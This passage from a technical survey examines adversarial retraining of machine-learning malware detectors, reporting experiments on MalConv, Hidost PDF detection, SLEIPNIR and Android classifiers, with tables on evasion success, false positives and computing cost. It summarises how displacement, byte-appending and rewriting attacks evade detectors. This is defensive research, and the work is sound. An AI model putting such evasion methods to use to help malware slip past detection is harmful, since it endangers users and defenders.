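Training on files with random appended bytes lowered the success rate of byte-appending attacks from 84% to 79%, while training on bytes chosen to mislead the model lowered it to 30%. Training on randomly rewritten files had no effect, and 26% of rewriting attacks still succeeded after 25,000 batches.

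As in the three-feature detector, retraining on a malicious file that already scores high hardly changes the model. Random changes to a file seldom exploit a weakness in the model, which is probably why retraining on them helped so little.

Random changes don't save much computation. Guided displacement and guided appending took at most 12–20% longer per file than their random versions. Guided rewriting was faster, averaging 132 seconds compared with 478 for random rewriting.

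### Most of the protection comes early

The gains from further training on displaced code fell steeply. The figures below are averages across models trained on files from shorter or longer searches.

| Stage of training | Altered files used | Displacement success | Reduction per 10,000 altered files |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 batches | 40,000 | 90% → 21% | 17 points |
| Next 45,000 batches | 180,000 | 21% → 14% | 0.4 points |

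By this measure, an altered file in the first stage helped about 44 times as much as one in the second. Percentage points slightly understate the later stage's benefit, because going from 21% to 14% removes a third of the attacks that still worked. But an attacker who has many different malicious files and needs only one to get through would have to try, on average, about five files against the model saved after 10,000 batches and about seven against the final one.

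Gains also shrank for the other two kinds of change. Training on rewritten code lowered the success rate of rewriting attacks from 26% to 15% in the first 10,000 batches and to 10% by the end. Training on appended bytes lowered the success rate of appending attacks from 84% to 35% and then to 30%. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a model may need few examples to learn to ignore clusters of misleading bytes, and more to handle the more complex changes to code.

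The first few examples can help even more when a malware family is almost entirely new to the detector. In *Phantomware*, the original MalConv model detected only one of 10 test files from a family called Vflooder. After retraining on five adversarial examples from a single attack, it detected the other nine. For another family, Mira, two adversarial examples were enough for the model to detect all the test files it had missed. These tests are tiny and, unlike the experiments above, measure whether retraining helps a detector recognise further files from a new campaign.

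Adding more files helps only if their labels are right. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), correctly labeled adversarial examples lowered the attack success rate on both data sets, while mislabeled examples of the same kind badly damaged the classifier.

### Clean performance recovers later

A defender who cared only about robustness could stop after 10,000 batches. One reason to continue is that the TPR at 0.1% FPR on unmodified files fell sharply at first and then partly recovered. The last column gives results for a model trained on equal shares of all three kinds of change.

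| Batches | Displacement | Rewriting | Appended bytes (1%) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 89.8% | 92.4% | 84.4% | 83.8% |
| 25,000 | 93.7% | 94.4% | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| 55,000 | 94.8% | 95.4% | 90.1% | 91.2% |

After 10,000 batches of displacement training, the detector missed 10.2% of ordinary malware, up from 3.9% before the training. Another 45,000 batches added little robustness but lowered the miss rate to 5.2%. A defender who stops training when the attack success rate levels off may therefore stop too early.

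Lucas and colleagues suspect that the early damage comes from large changes to the model's weights. Attacks often succeed at the beginning, and each success produces a large error to correct. This would explain why displacement, which succeeded far more often than rewriting, also did more damage to the TPR.

Whether the remaining loss is worth accepting depends on how much malware arrives in altered form. Suppose that a share *q* of malicious files have displaced code and the rest are unmodified. The original detector misses 90% of the altered files and 3.9% of the others. The fully retrained detector misses 14% and 5.2%. Retraining reduces the total number of misses if

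(90 − 14) × *q* > (5.2 − 3.9) × (1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 1.7%. For the model saved after 10,000 batches, the same calculation gives 8.4%. The longer training makes retraining worthwhile at a much lower rate of attack.

The calculation leaves out the cost of training and assumes that every attacker knows the model completely. Real attackers usually know less, so they would succeed less often against the original detector, and the break-even share would be higher.

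None of the models got back to 96.1%. Lucas and colleagues stopped after one pass through the data because of the computing time and because robustness and clean TPR were improving more slowly. The experiment doesn't show whether more passes would have closed the gap.

### Searching longer for each altered file

A defender can use more computation on each altered file instead of making more altered files. Lucas and colleagues varied how many passes the displacement attack could make over a file during training, but still allowed up to 200 passes for the attacks used in testing. The last column is the average time per file multiplied by the 220,000 files in a full training run.

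| Passes per file in training | Displacement success | Seconds per file | Processor time for 220,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28 | 71 days |
| 3 | 16% | 45 | 115 days |
| 5 | 13% | 63 | 160 days |
| 10 | 9% | 101 | 257 days |

A single pass removed 60 of the original 90 points. The next two passes removed 14 more points and added 17 seconds per file, and the seven passes after that removed another 7 points and added 56 seconds per file. Stopping after three passes seems sensible, at least if displacement is the only concern.

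The length of the search had little effect on clean performance. After 55,000 batches, the TPR was between 94.6% and 95.0% for all four settings. Computing time limits how long the search can run.

Longer searches were more valuable against attacks not included in training. Displacement training with one pass per file lowered the success rate of appended-byte attacks only from 84% to 79%, while training with ten passes lowered it to 55%.

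Lucas and colleagues attribute this to the order of steps in the displacement attack. The attack first moves code, which is more like rewriting than appending. Later passes adjust the filler instructions to mislead the model, and misleading bytes in the middle of a file somewhat resemble misleading bytes at the end. A defender who tested only against displacement would have seen little reason to run those later passes.

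Longer searches also helped against rewriting attacks. Training with one rewriting pass per file reduced the attacks' success rate to 18%, and training with ten passes reduced it to 7%. The rewriting method has four types of edit, and repeated passes combine them in ways that one pass cannot.

### Larger changes can ruin the detector

Altering each training file more heavily made little difference against attacks that displace code. Training only on files altered with the 1% budget left an average attack success rate of 20%, even though the tests included budgets of 3% and 5%. Adding those larger budgets to the training lowered the rate to 16%. After 55,000 batches, clean TPR was 95.5% with the 1% budget alone and 95.0% with all three budgets.

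For appended bytes, training on the 1% budget, or on 1% and 3% together, made the model more robust. When Lucas and colleagues also included the 5% budget, the clean TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 96% to 17%.

The resulting detector was also easier to attack than the original. Displacement, appending and rewriting each succeeded 94% of the time, although rewriting had succeeded only 26% of the time before any retraining. This can happen because the FPR is fixed. If a model gives many benign files high scores, the threshold must be very high to keep false positives at 0.1%, so even a slight drop in score is enough for malware to evade detection.

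Training on examples with more altered bytes also lowered clean accuracy in Magika, Google's model for identifying file types. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports clean accuracy of 99% without adversarial examples, 97% when the training examples had up to 10 altered bytes and below 90% with up to 15. The training helped against attacks that changed about five bytes, but attacks that changed more bytes still succeeded.

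Magika's result is only loosely comparable with MalConv's. Magika sorts files by type rather than detecting malware, and the researchers made the training examples against its public version instead of the model they were training. They decided not to pursue the defence, partly because even a small loss of accuracy in a system that large affects millions of users.

### Protection against other kinds of change

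A vendor can't know which change an attacker will choose. The following table compares the models after 55,000 batches. The displacement and rewriting rows average over different search lengths. The method in the Greedy row doesn't produce working programs.

| Training | Displacement success | Rewriting success | Appended-byte success | Clean TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
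| Displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| Rewriting | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| Appended bytes (1%) | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| Greedy (1%) | 67% | 22% | 54% | 86% |
| All three attacks | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

Each model trained on a single attack did best against that attack, but protection against the others was uneven. Training on displacement attacks protected against rewriting attacks almost as well as training on rewriting did, but a model trained on rewritten code still let through 81% of displacement attacks. After the first 10,000 batches, more rewriting samples added almost no protection against the other two attacks.

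The Greedy perturbation tests whether a defender can train on altered programs without keeping them working. It finds the bytes that most affect the model's classification, up to 1% of the file, and replaces them with the values that mislead the model most, after which the file no longer runs. Training on these broken files lowered the success of all three attacks, but it protected the model less than training on working programs of the right kind, and clean TPR fell by ten points. When the limit was raised to 3% and 5%, clean performance fell much further and the attacks succeeded more often.

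Training on all three attacks gave the most even protection. When attackers appended bytes, 21% of attacks succeeded against the mixed model, compared with 30% against the model trained only on that attack. The mixed model was trained on only a third as many files with appended bytes, but displacement training also helps against that attack. Against displacement and rewriting, it did somewhat worse than the best specialised models, which let through 9% and 7% of attacks respectively. Its clean TPR was 91%, a considerable loss, and Lucas and colleagues attribute much of that loss to the appended bytes. They suggest that several models, each trained on a different attack, might work better together.

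They also attacked the mixed model with changes it had not trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of the file. These succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 77% against the original model. Training on all three attacks therefore also helped against unfamiliar changes, but it lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points, compared with 63 to 76 for displacement and appending. Some of the new changes occasionally broke the program, so real attackers would have had less success against both models.

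Podschwadt and Takabi found the same unevenness in a small Android experiment. They adversarially trained a network with one gradient-based attack and tested it with twelve. The success rate fell from 100% to 7.8% for the attack used in training, from 100% to 27.5% for another attack that only adds features, and only from 77.1% to 62.5% for one that uses a neural network to generate altered apps. An attack that removes features typical of malware, which is harder to do in a working program, still succeeded every time. The data set had just 398 apps, and only about 50 malicious apps were used for testing, so the exact figures are unreliable.

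Lucas and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on AvastNet, another raw-byte network. The attacks were more successful against it, possibly because it reads only 512 KB of a file, so the altered bytes make up more of its input. The trends were otherwise the same. Training on displacement or rewriting helped most against the attack used in training and less against others. The researchers did not have the computing time to train AvastNet on appended bytes.

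### The computing bill

Altering a raw program without breaking it is slow. The rewriting attack originally took an average of 4,424 seconds per file, so the 220,000 altered files for one training run would have taken about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues limited the number of passes, removed needless computation and fixed the rare cases in which the software ran for days. With five passes, the average fell from 2,116 seconds to 132. They also spread the work over more than 140 processes on 13 servers, and a run then took one to ten days.

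Parallel computing shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. In a 2024 follow-up, Lucas and colleagues estimated that training each model had taken between 12 and 463 days of processor time, including about 174 days for the one trained on all three attacks. Testing a single model took another 1 to 35 days.

The follow-up introduced a faster method, GreedyBlock. Like Greedy, it inserts misleading bytes without keeping the program intact, but it groups them into one to five continuous blocks, as real displacement and appending attacks do. It alters one file in each batch instead of half the files. It also uses dropout, which randomly blanks out some of the network's input and internal values during training so that the model can't depend too much on a few bytes.

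| Model | Success of the most successful attack | Clean TPR | Processor time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 96% | not counted |
| Trained on all three attacks | 33% | 91% | about 174 days |
| Best GreedyBlock model | 17% | 96% | about 11 days |

GreedyBlock did better on every measure with a smaller share of altered files. A detector can evidently become more robust without more altered files, and without a clean TPR as low as the mixed model's.

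The comparison favors the new method in two ways. Lucas and colleagues trained 375 models with different settings and chose the best by its results on the same 100 files used for the figures in the table, so its results on new files might be worse. The 11 days also cover only that model, while attacking all the models took several months. Since the method changed several things at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the grouped bytes, the dropout or the smaller share of altered files.

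### One round compared with several

The MalConv models received newly altered files throughout training, whereas adversarial retraining uses a single batch. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) measured what further rounds of retraining add. They use the term "bilevel optimisation" for the nested min-max objective given earlier.

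The researchers trained a random forest on static features of Windows programs and attacked it with MAB-malware, a reinforcement-learning method that tests changes to a file and then removes the unnecessary ones. In the single-round version, they attacked the malware in the training set, added the successful adversarial examples to that set and retrained the forest. In the repeated version, they attacked the same original malware after each retraining, keeping all earlier adversarial examples, until the attack found no new ones.

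The experiment covered three malware families separately, with 250 malicious and 250 benign files for each.

| Family | Attack success, no retraining | After one round | After repeated rounds | New adversarial examples in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 130, 139, 5, 4 |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% | 128, 118, 25, 99, 1 |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 155, 155, 155 |

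One round of retraining was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat. Repeated rounds brought the attack success rate close to zero for Mokes, DCRat and Strab. Clean accuracy stayed at 100% for Mokes and rose from 90% to 98% for Strab and from 98% to 100% for DCRat.

These percentages come from very few files. The 1.9% success rate for Strab is one file in 53, and the other two families also had about 50 malicious test files each. Even if no attack in 50 succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. For Strab, the average number of queries to the detector per successful attack rose from 31 to 3,118. Jurečková and colleagues present this as a large increase in the attacker's effort, but the second figure comes from the one successful attack. There were also too few benign files to reveal a change of a few tenths of a point in the FPR, which would matter a good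 deal in use.

Repeated rounds also gave the DCRat detector more adversarial examples, 465 compared with 155 from one round. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger number rather than from later examples targeting newer versions of the model. A fairer test would have compared the repeatedly retrained detector with one retrained once on 465 examples made against the original detector.

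Evidence from the dynamic-analysis model supports using several rounds of retraining. In Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' experiment, attacks on the original model often succeeded with as few as 10 changes, and the success rate fell over the first few of the 15 rounds. They also hardened a version that assigns malware to families. Almost every attack on that version succeeded before adversarial training, and almost every attack still succeeded after ordinary gradient-based training. After 15 rounds of training with realistic changes, new attacking agents succeeded in 0% of attempts when allowed up to 1,000 changes and 0.5% when allowed up to 2,000.

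The round-by-round counts for the three Windows families show how hard it is to tell when retraining has stopped helping. For Mokes, the number of new adversarial examples dropped from 139 to 5 and stayed low. For Strab, it fell to 25 and then rose back to 99, so a defender who took the drop as success would have stopped too soon. For DCRat, the attack found 155 new examples three times in a row, then none after the third retraining.

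## Why benign files start to look malicious

Adversarial examples tend to have features that the detector associates with benign software. Training the detector to label these examples as malware weakens that association, so benign files with the same features get higher malware scores. The size of the increase depends largely on how many benign and malicious files share those features.

### Counting the files in one region

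Take a region of feature space in which every file has identical features, and suppose that the training data has 1,000 benign and 10 malicious files there. The detector has to give all 1,010 files the same score, because nothing it reads distinguishes them. If that score is p, the total loss on these files is

−10 ln p − 1,000 ln(1 − p).

Suppose the detector gives the same probability p of being malicious to every file in a region that holds 1,000 benign files and 10 malicious ones. The training loss is lowest when p equals the malicious share of the files, 10 ÷ 1,010, or about 1%. The detector therefore passes every file in the region, including the ten malicious ones. The defender then adds modified malware samples that land in the same region.

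| Modified samples added | Malicious files in the region | Benign files in the region | Score that minimises the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 510 | 1,000 | 0.34 |
| 990 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 2,010 | 1,000 | 0.67 |

The detector starts flagging the region once the defender has added more than 990 samples if the threshold is 0.5, while 500 are enough if it is 0.3. In both cases the verdict changes for every file in the region at once, and the detector can catch the malware there only by flagging all 1,000 benign files. If the training data has 100,000 benign files in total, this region alone adds one percentage point to the FPR, ten times the total allowed for a detector that has to stay at 0.1%.

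Flagging the region may still be the right decision, depending on what share of the files found there in actual use is malicious. The 50% in the table doesn't measure this, since the defender chose how many samples to add. The detector raises 100 false alarms for every hit if attackers never move into the region, but half its alerts may be right if they move there in large numbers. The number of modified samples is in effect a forecast of what attackers will do, though defenders often choose it for other reasons, such as how many samples they had time to make.

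The same 500 samples would do no direct harm in a region without benign files.

Decision trees come close to this simple picture because each leaf gives the same score to every file that reaches it. A neural network also changes its scores for files that only resemble the training samples. In the three-feature detector described earlier, a single training step on one modified sample raised a benign file's score from 0.03 to 0.16, even though the two had different features.

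### More false alarms or more missed malware

The damage can appear in either of two measurements, depending on whether the vendor changes the threshold. Suppose a detector flags files scoring above 0.9, and 100 of 100,000 benign test files do so, for a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. If retraining lifts another 1,000 benign files to 0.95 and the vendor leaves the threshold alone, the FPR rises to 1.1%.

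The vendor can instead move the threshold to just above 0.95. If the original 100 files score higher than that, the FPR returns to 0.1%. But the detector now misses all malware that scores between 0.9 and the new threshold, including the modified samples that the retraining was supposed to catch. If 600 of 10,000 malicious test files fall in that range, the TPR drops by six percentage points.

Studies that hold the FPR fixed can only show the harm from retraining as a lower TPR, as when the TPR of one MalConv model fell to 17%. Studies that keep the model's default threshold show it as a higher FPR. A reader who checks only the FPR in the first kind of study, or only the TPR in the second, will wrongly conclude that retraining did no harm.

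### Six detectors with the same data

The clearest small experiment on false positives comes from Al-Dujaili and colleagues, who call their training framework SLEIPNIR. They collected Windows programs and labelled a file benign if no antivirus engine on the scanning service VirusTotal flagged it, and malicious if more than half did. They took 19,000 files of each class, trained on 60%, used 20% to choose each final model, and tested on the remaining 3,800 malicious and 3,800 benign files.

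They trained the same neural network six times, once on unaltered files only and five times with a different attack altering the malware in every training batch. All the attacks could only add features, which were the names of Windows functions that a program might call. Four attacks searched for the altered file with the highest loss, and differed in how they turned the gradient into yes/no choices. Two of these followed the gradient in small fractional steps and then rounded every feature to 0 or 1, one with a fixed cut-off and the other with random cut-offs. The third could change many features per step, and the fourth changed one. The fifth attack was the one Grosse and colleagues had used on Android apps.

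In the table, "own attack" means the attack that supplied the training samples. The last column gives the number of distinct malicious feature lists used in training, divided by the number that would have been used without any attack.

| Training attack | FPR | Unaltered malware missed | Success of own attack, before → after training | Distinct samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 8.1% | – | 1.0 |
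| Random rounding | 11.8% | 5.7% | 99.7% → 5.9% | 4.0 |
| Fixed rounding | 9.6% | 6.4% | 99.7% → 6.4% | 2.6 |
| Many features per step | 8.2% | 7.6% | 99.7% → 7.6% | 3.5 |
| One feature per step | 9.1% | 7.6% | 41.7% → 7.9% | 1.0 |
| Grosse and colleagues' attack | 4.3% | 14.0% | 99.7% → 15.6% | 1.6 |

Training with random rounding gave the best protection. The resulting detector missed 5.7% of unaltered malware, and the attack added almost nothing to that rate. Compared with a detector trained without adversarial examples, it wrongly flagged about 137 more benign files and missed about 91 fewer unaltered malicious ones. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points because the test set had equal numbers of each class, so the two changes nearly cancelled. They would not cancel on a vendor's files, where benign programs vastly outnumber malware.

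Al-Dujaili and colleagues give much the same explanation for the rise in false positives as the one based on the region count. The attack makes malicious feature lists resemble those of benign files, so some benign test files resemble the altered lists. The additional malicious samples also make the model more confident in areas where the training data had contained little malware, which would explain the fall in misses.

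The number of distinct samples does not seem to determine how much the FPR rises. If it did, the attack that changed many features per step would have been nearly as harmful as random rounding. That attack produced 3.5 times as many distinct samples as ordinary training, but the FPR did not change. Changing one feature per step produced no more distinct samples than ordinary training, and the FPR rose by 0.9 points, though a difference that small could be chance with 3,800 benign files. Al-Dujaili and colleagues point out that their count ignores where the samples lie in relation to benign files, and they leave that question to later work.

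The unchanged FPR came with weaker protection, however. Grosse and colleagues' attack succeeded 68.4% of the time against the detector trained on many-feature changes, compared with 35.0% against the one trained with random rounding. Broad protection may therefore still raise the FPR, even though adding modified samples did not by itself. The experiment also varied only the kind of modified sample and replaced the same share of each batch for all five attacks, so it can't test the part of the region example in which the defender keeps adding more.

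In the last row of the table, by contrast, training with Grosse and colleagues' attack nearly halved the FPR, but the detector missed 14% of unaltered malware. Al-Dujaili and colleagues suggest that this attack raises the network's "benign" output without regard to its "malicious" one, so the samples it produces may not fall where the model is least confident in the malicious label. This explanation is tentative, because the network converts its two outputs into probabilities that add up to one, and raising one ought to lower the other.

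Lowering the threshold of the detector without adversarial training would also have produced more false positives and fewer misses. With only one pair of error rates for each model, we can't tell how much of the 3.6-point rise in the false positive rate comes from a worse ability to separate clean files from malicious ones, and how much from a general shift towards flagging files. A lower threshold alone is unlikely to have stopped an attack that succeeded 99.7% of the time, so the training probably did more than that. But the baseline false positive rate of 8.2% is about 80 times what a vendor would accept, and the results don't show what would happen near 0.1%.

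### The reported rates of 85% and 67%

Some reported false positive rates are much higher than these. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) write in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* that earlier adversarial training raised the rate to as high as 85% for a PDF malware classifier and to 67% for an Android classifier, but this description of both numbers is somewhat misleading.

The PDF figure comes from the slides of a talk, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Evans, 2017), on work with Weilin Xu and Yanjun Qi at the University of Virginia. The group tested Hidost, a detector by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov. The version in the talk is a random forest that classifies a PDF by its structure, meaning the paths from the document's root to each object. The group's genetic attack modified malicious PDFs by deleting objects and by inserting or substituting objects from benign PDFs. It opened each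 result in a vulnerable version of Adobe Reader to confirm that the file was still malicious. Starting from 500 malicious PDFs, the attack eventually found a variant of each that evaded the original detector. The researchers then retrained Hidost twice on evasive files and measured the FPR on two sets.

| Detector | FPR on "Genome" | FPR on Contagio's benign files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
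| Retrained once | 78% | 30% |
| Retrained twice | 85% | 53% |

The false positive rate was 53% on the benign files in Contagio, a public collection of clean and malicious PDFs. The 85% rate comes from the other set, which the slides call "genome" but don't define. In research on this attack, "genome" usually means the benign PDFs that supply the inserted objects, and Chen and colleagues use it that way. If the slides do too, the 85% was measured on the benign files most likely to be misclassified, because the detector was retrained on malware containing pieces of them. A detector that flags 53% of ordinary clean documents is useless anyway, but the 85% is not an estimate of the false positive rate on a typical collection.

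An earlier slide deck, *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2016), shows that the effect of retraining depended heavily on which benign files were used. It compares preliminary results from November 2016 for retraining with and without new benign files.

| Detector | FPR on benign samples | Attack success | Accuracy on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 100% | 99.83% |
| Retrained without new benign files | 77% | 49% | 99.83% |
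| Retrained with new benign files | 0.0% | 100% | 99.83% |

The new benign files removed the false positives, but also all of the protection. Benign files again outnumbered malicious ones in the region, so the classifier went back to passing the malware there as benign.

The detector that wrongly flagged 77% of benign files was still 99.83% accurate on the ordinary test set, as the last column shows. Both figures can't come from the same test set unless fewer than one file in 400 is benign. The 77% must therefore have been measured on other benign files, and accuracy on the ordinary test set didn't reveal the problem.

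By February 2017 the group had found a better compromise. In a later talk, also called *Classifiers Under Attack* (Evans, 2017), the detector retrained on evasive files and all the benign samples available to the attacker had an FPR of 7% and an attack success rate of 11%. An FPR of 7% is still far too high for use, but it is much lower than 85%. The detector and its features appear to have been the same, so most of the false positives in the worst case came from the choice of training data. The comparison between the talks is loose because the figures come from slides that give few details of the set-up.

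The Android figure seems to be a misreading. Chen and colleagues attribute it to a 2016 experiment by Grosse and colleagues, in which the attack success rate fell from 73% to 67% after retraining on 100 adversarial examples. That 67% is the share of previously detected malware that evaded detection after being altered, so it is a kind of false negative rate. Grosse and colleagues report no false positive rate for the retrained networks, only false negatives, attack success and the number of changes an attack needed. Their undefended networks wrongly flagged between 0.3% and about 7% of benign apps.

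Chen and colleagues also retrained their own PDF classifiers, with far milder effects. Their neural network used the same kind of structural features as Hidost, and they limited the changes to inserting or deleting a set number of branches in the document's tree. Precision was 99.94% before retraining and between 99.88% and 99.94% afterwards, with recall unchanged at 99.97%. On a test set with about 3,400 malicious PDFs, this means roughly two false alarms for the original model and four for the worst retrained one. Verified training, a stricter method, raised the FPR to 0.56%.

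Some of these models gained very little robustness from retraining, so their small loss of precision does not prove that retraining is harmless when the changes are limited. The model trained against insertions in up to 41 of the 42 branches kept a precision of 99.91%, but every gradient attack of the kind it was trained on still succeeded. The model trained on single insertions and single deletions resisted 84.6% of single-insertion attacks, all of which had succeeded against the original, and raised about two more false alarms. An attack without limits still found an evasive list of features for more than 99% of the malware.

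### When the features can't tell the files apart

Adding benign files to the training data can make a classifier more likely to label a region of feature space benign, but it can't separate altered malware from benign software when both produce the same features. Any detector that reads only those features will either miss malware or raise false alarms.

Maiorca, Demontis and colleagues examined this limit in *Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017), a study of malicious files in Adobe's old format for web animations and games. They found that slightly altered files could evade a detector based on static features, and that retraining on those files did not always make it robust. They argued that retraining fell short because the altered files' features had become indistinguishable from those of benign files. A better learning algorithm does not help in that situation, and the defender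 needs additional features.

Benign files can start to look malicious even without adversarial examples. Trend Micro's *Making Machine Learning Systems Robust for Security* describes PTCH_NOPLE, a malware family that patches dnsapi.dll, a Windows file that helps the computer look up internet addresses. The patched file is labeled malicious in the training data, although most of its content is the original Microsoft code. Trend Micro says some machine-learning detectors have higher false positive rates as a result, but it gives no figures and does not name the products.

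This is the same problem as in the region example, but with real files, and the benign ones are on almost every Windows computer. A false positive on one of them, like McAfee's on svchost.exe, does far more harm than a test set reflects, because the test set counts the file only once.

Trend Micro checks other information before acting on the verdict. An exact list of approved files is hard to maintain because dnsapi.dll exists in so many versions, so the company computes a similarity hash, a short code that stays nearly the same when a file changes slightly, and compares it with the codes of known legitimate versions. If the codes are close and the two files have the same chain of digital signatures, the product can treat the detection as a false positive. The signatures are needed because a copy patched by an attacker also resembles the original, but normally only the program's publisher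 can sign a changed version.

Broken training samples can also cause false positives by teaching the detector to flag harmless files. They can easily outnumber the working ones if nobody checks that the samples still run. When Trend Micro altered a malicious program by combining changes at random, only about 3% of the resulting files still ran.

### Whether robustness and accuracy have to conflict

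Researchers who work on image classifiers have long argued about whether this kind of loss is unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case that it is, proving that robustness and accuracy conflict in a simple setting. They conflict because an ordinary classifier gains accuracy from many slightly informative features that an attacker can easily change, and a robust classifier can't rely on those features.

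An example with invented numbers applies this argument to malware and shows which files get misclassified. Suppose a detector uses one feature that attackers can't change, which correctly classifies 95% of files in each class, and 101 weak features that they can set freely, each correct 65% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of the weak features is wrong on only about 0.1% of files. But an attacker can make the weak features of any malicious file match those of a benign one, and then the vote misses it.

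To catch altered malware, the detector must flag every file whose strong feature indicates malware, even if all the other features look benign. It can also keep flagging files that the features' combined vote classifies as malicious.

| Detector | FPR | Unaltered malware caught | Altered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Strong feature or majority vote | 5.1% | over 99.9% | 95% |

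No amount of training data would improve the second row, because the conflict comes from the features themselves. Since attackers alter only malware, the resulting errors are all on benign files. With images, an attacker may alter a picture of any class, so the errors would be spread across all classes.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) provides a way to measure the two sides of the exchange. It splits a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

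robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. The paper's training method, TRADES, has a loss term for each. The first term rewards accuracy on the original data, and the second pushes the boundary away from that data. The defender sets the weight between them to choose how much accuracy to risk.

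The SLEIPNIR results can be split the same way. With the two classes weighted equally, the untreated detector had a natural error of about 8.1% and a boundary error of about 45.8%. Training with random rounding changed these to about 8.7% and 0.1%, so robust error, their sum, fell from roughly 54% to 9%. This sum doesn't reveal that the FPR rose from 8.2% to 11.8%, because it weights false alarms and missed malicious files equally. A vendor who trained with such a loss would need to weight the classes separately.

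*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that the conflict is inherent in real data. It calls data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, the paper proves that some classifier is perfectly accurate and resists every change smaller than r. The proof constructs a function that is positive on one class and negative on the other. The function's value changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance, which is too slow for a small change to an example to alter its sign. Four standard image data sets were separated by much more than the perturbations researchers normally allow.

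This proves that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training does worse on clean data than ordinary training because the number of samples is limited. The loss is convex, so training can't have got stuck in a poor solution. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the paper reports that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%.

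If a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy, more data should help. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that it does in one idealised case, noiseless linear regression, where a method that also learns from unlabelled examples removes the tradeoff. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found no consensus on what causes the loss in practice.

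### Which conditions hold for software

The separation result depends on how distance is measured, and for software the natural measure is the changes an attacker can make to a file. Two photographs of different objects differ in thousands of pixels, but a clean dnsapi.dll and a patched one may have opposite labels and differ in only a small part of the file. The classes can therefore be very close together when distance is measured in bytes. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured only images, so its results give no reason to expect wide gaps between malware and benign programs.

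When a detector uses yes/no features and an attacker can only add them, a benign file that has every feature of some malicious file creates an unavoidable conflict. The attacker can add the missing features to the malicious file until the two files have identical features, so the detector must either flag both or miss the malware. With features like SLEIPNIR's, this applies to any benign program that can call all the Windows functions that some malicious program calls. A large benign application and a small malicious one could easily form such a pair. A tight perturbation budget would hide the problem in an experiment, but a real attacker does not have to stay within it. The attacker does need the modified program to work, so some of these collisions may exist only in feature space.

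The three-feature detector is an example of avoidable harm. Its malicious file had the features [1,0,0], and the benign file whose score rose had [0,1,1]. An attacker who can only add features could not turn the malicious file into the benign one, because the benign file lacks the first feature. A detector that relied on that feature alone would catch every altered version and leave the benign file's score low. The score rose because one training step changed weights that the two files shared, and further training on enough similar benign files could have corrected it.

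Real detectors probably suffer from both kinds at once. Hidost's FPR fell from 85% to 7% after retraining with more benign files, which suggests that much of the damage was avoidable. Some of the remaining 7% may be avoidable too, but the patched system files and the Flash study indicate that some could persist whatever the training data, unless the detector uses features that an attacker can't copy from benign files.

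## How the model, the features and the share of modified samples change the result

How much retraining helps or harms a detector also depends on the kind of model and the features it uses. Bostani and colleagues tested the effect of both on Android malware detection, training more than 1,000 detectors and running more than 3,000 tests, which took over six months. They call their framework Rubik because they treat adversarial training as a puzzle in which changing one setting alters the effect of the others.

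The experiments used two collections of apps, and about one app in ten is malicious in each. DREBIN20 has about 150,000 apps from 2016 to 2018, and an app counts as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. APIGraph has about 323,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, and the threshold is 15 engines.

The researchers described each app with one of two sets of yes/no features. The DREBIN feature set, which shares its name with an older collection of apps, covers about 1.5 million permissions, function calls, network addresses and similar features, of which the researchers kept the 10,000 most distinctive. Any one app has only a small fraction of these, so the set is sparse. The RAMDA feature set has 379 features and is dense, meaning that an app has a larger fraction of them.

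They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree five levels deep and a deep neural network on these features. The SVM gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the features an app has, while the neural network can combine features in many more ways.

Most of the training used two feature-space attacks, PGD and JSMA. PGD usually finds samples that the model misclassifies with more confidence than those JSMA finds. For testing, Bostani and colleagues used two realistic attacks on 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught. PK-Greedy, which Pierazzi and colleagues built, uses full knowledge of the model to add code containing the benign features that influence it most. EvadeDroid uses only the model's outputs.

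### What the two scores measure

Bostani and colleagues report performance on unmodified apps as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

A false alarm lowers F1 as much as a miss does, and benign apps that the detector correctly passes don't affect it. Detectors with very different false positive rates can therefore have the same F1. The four invented detectors below each scan 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign apps.

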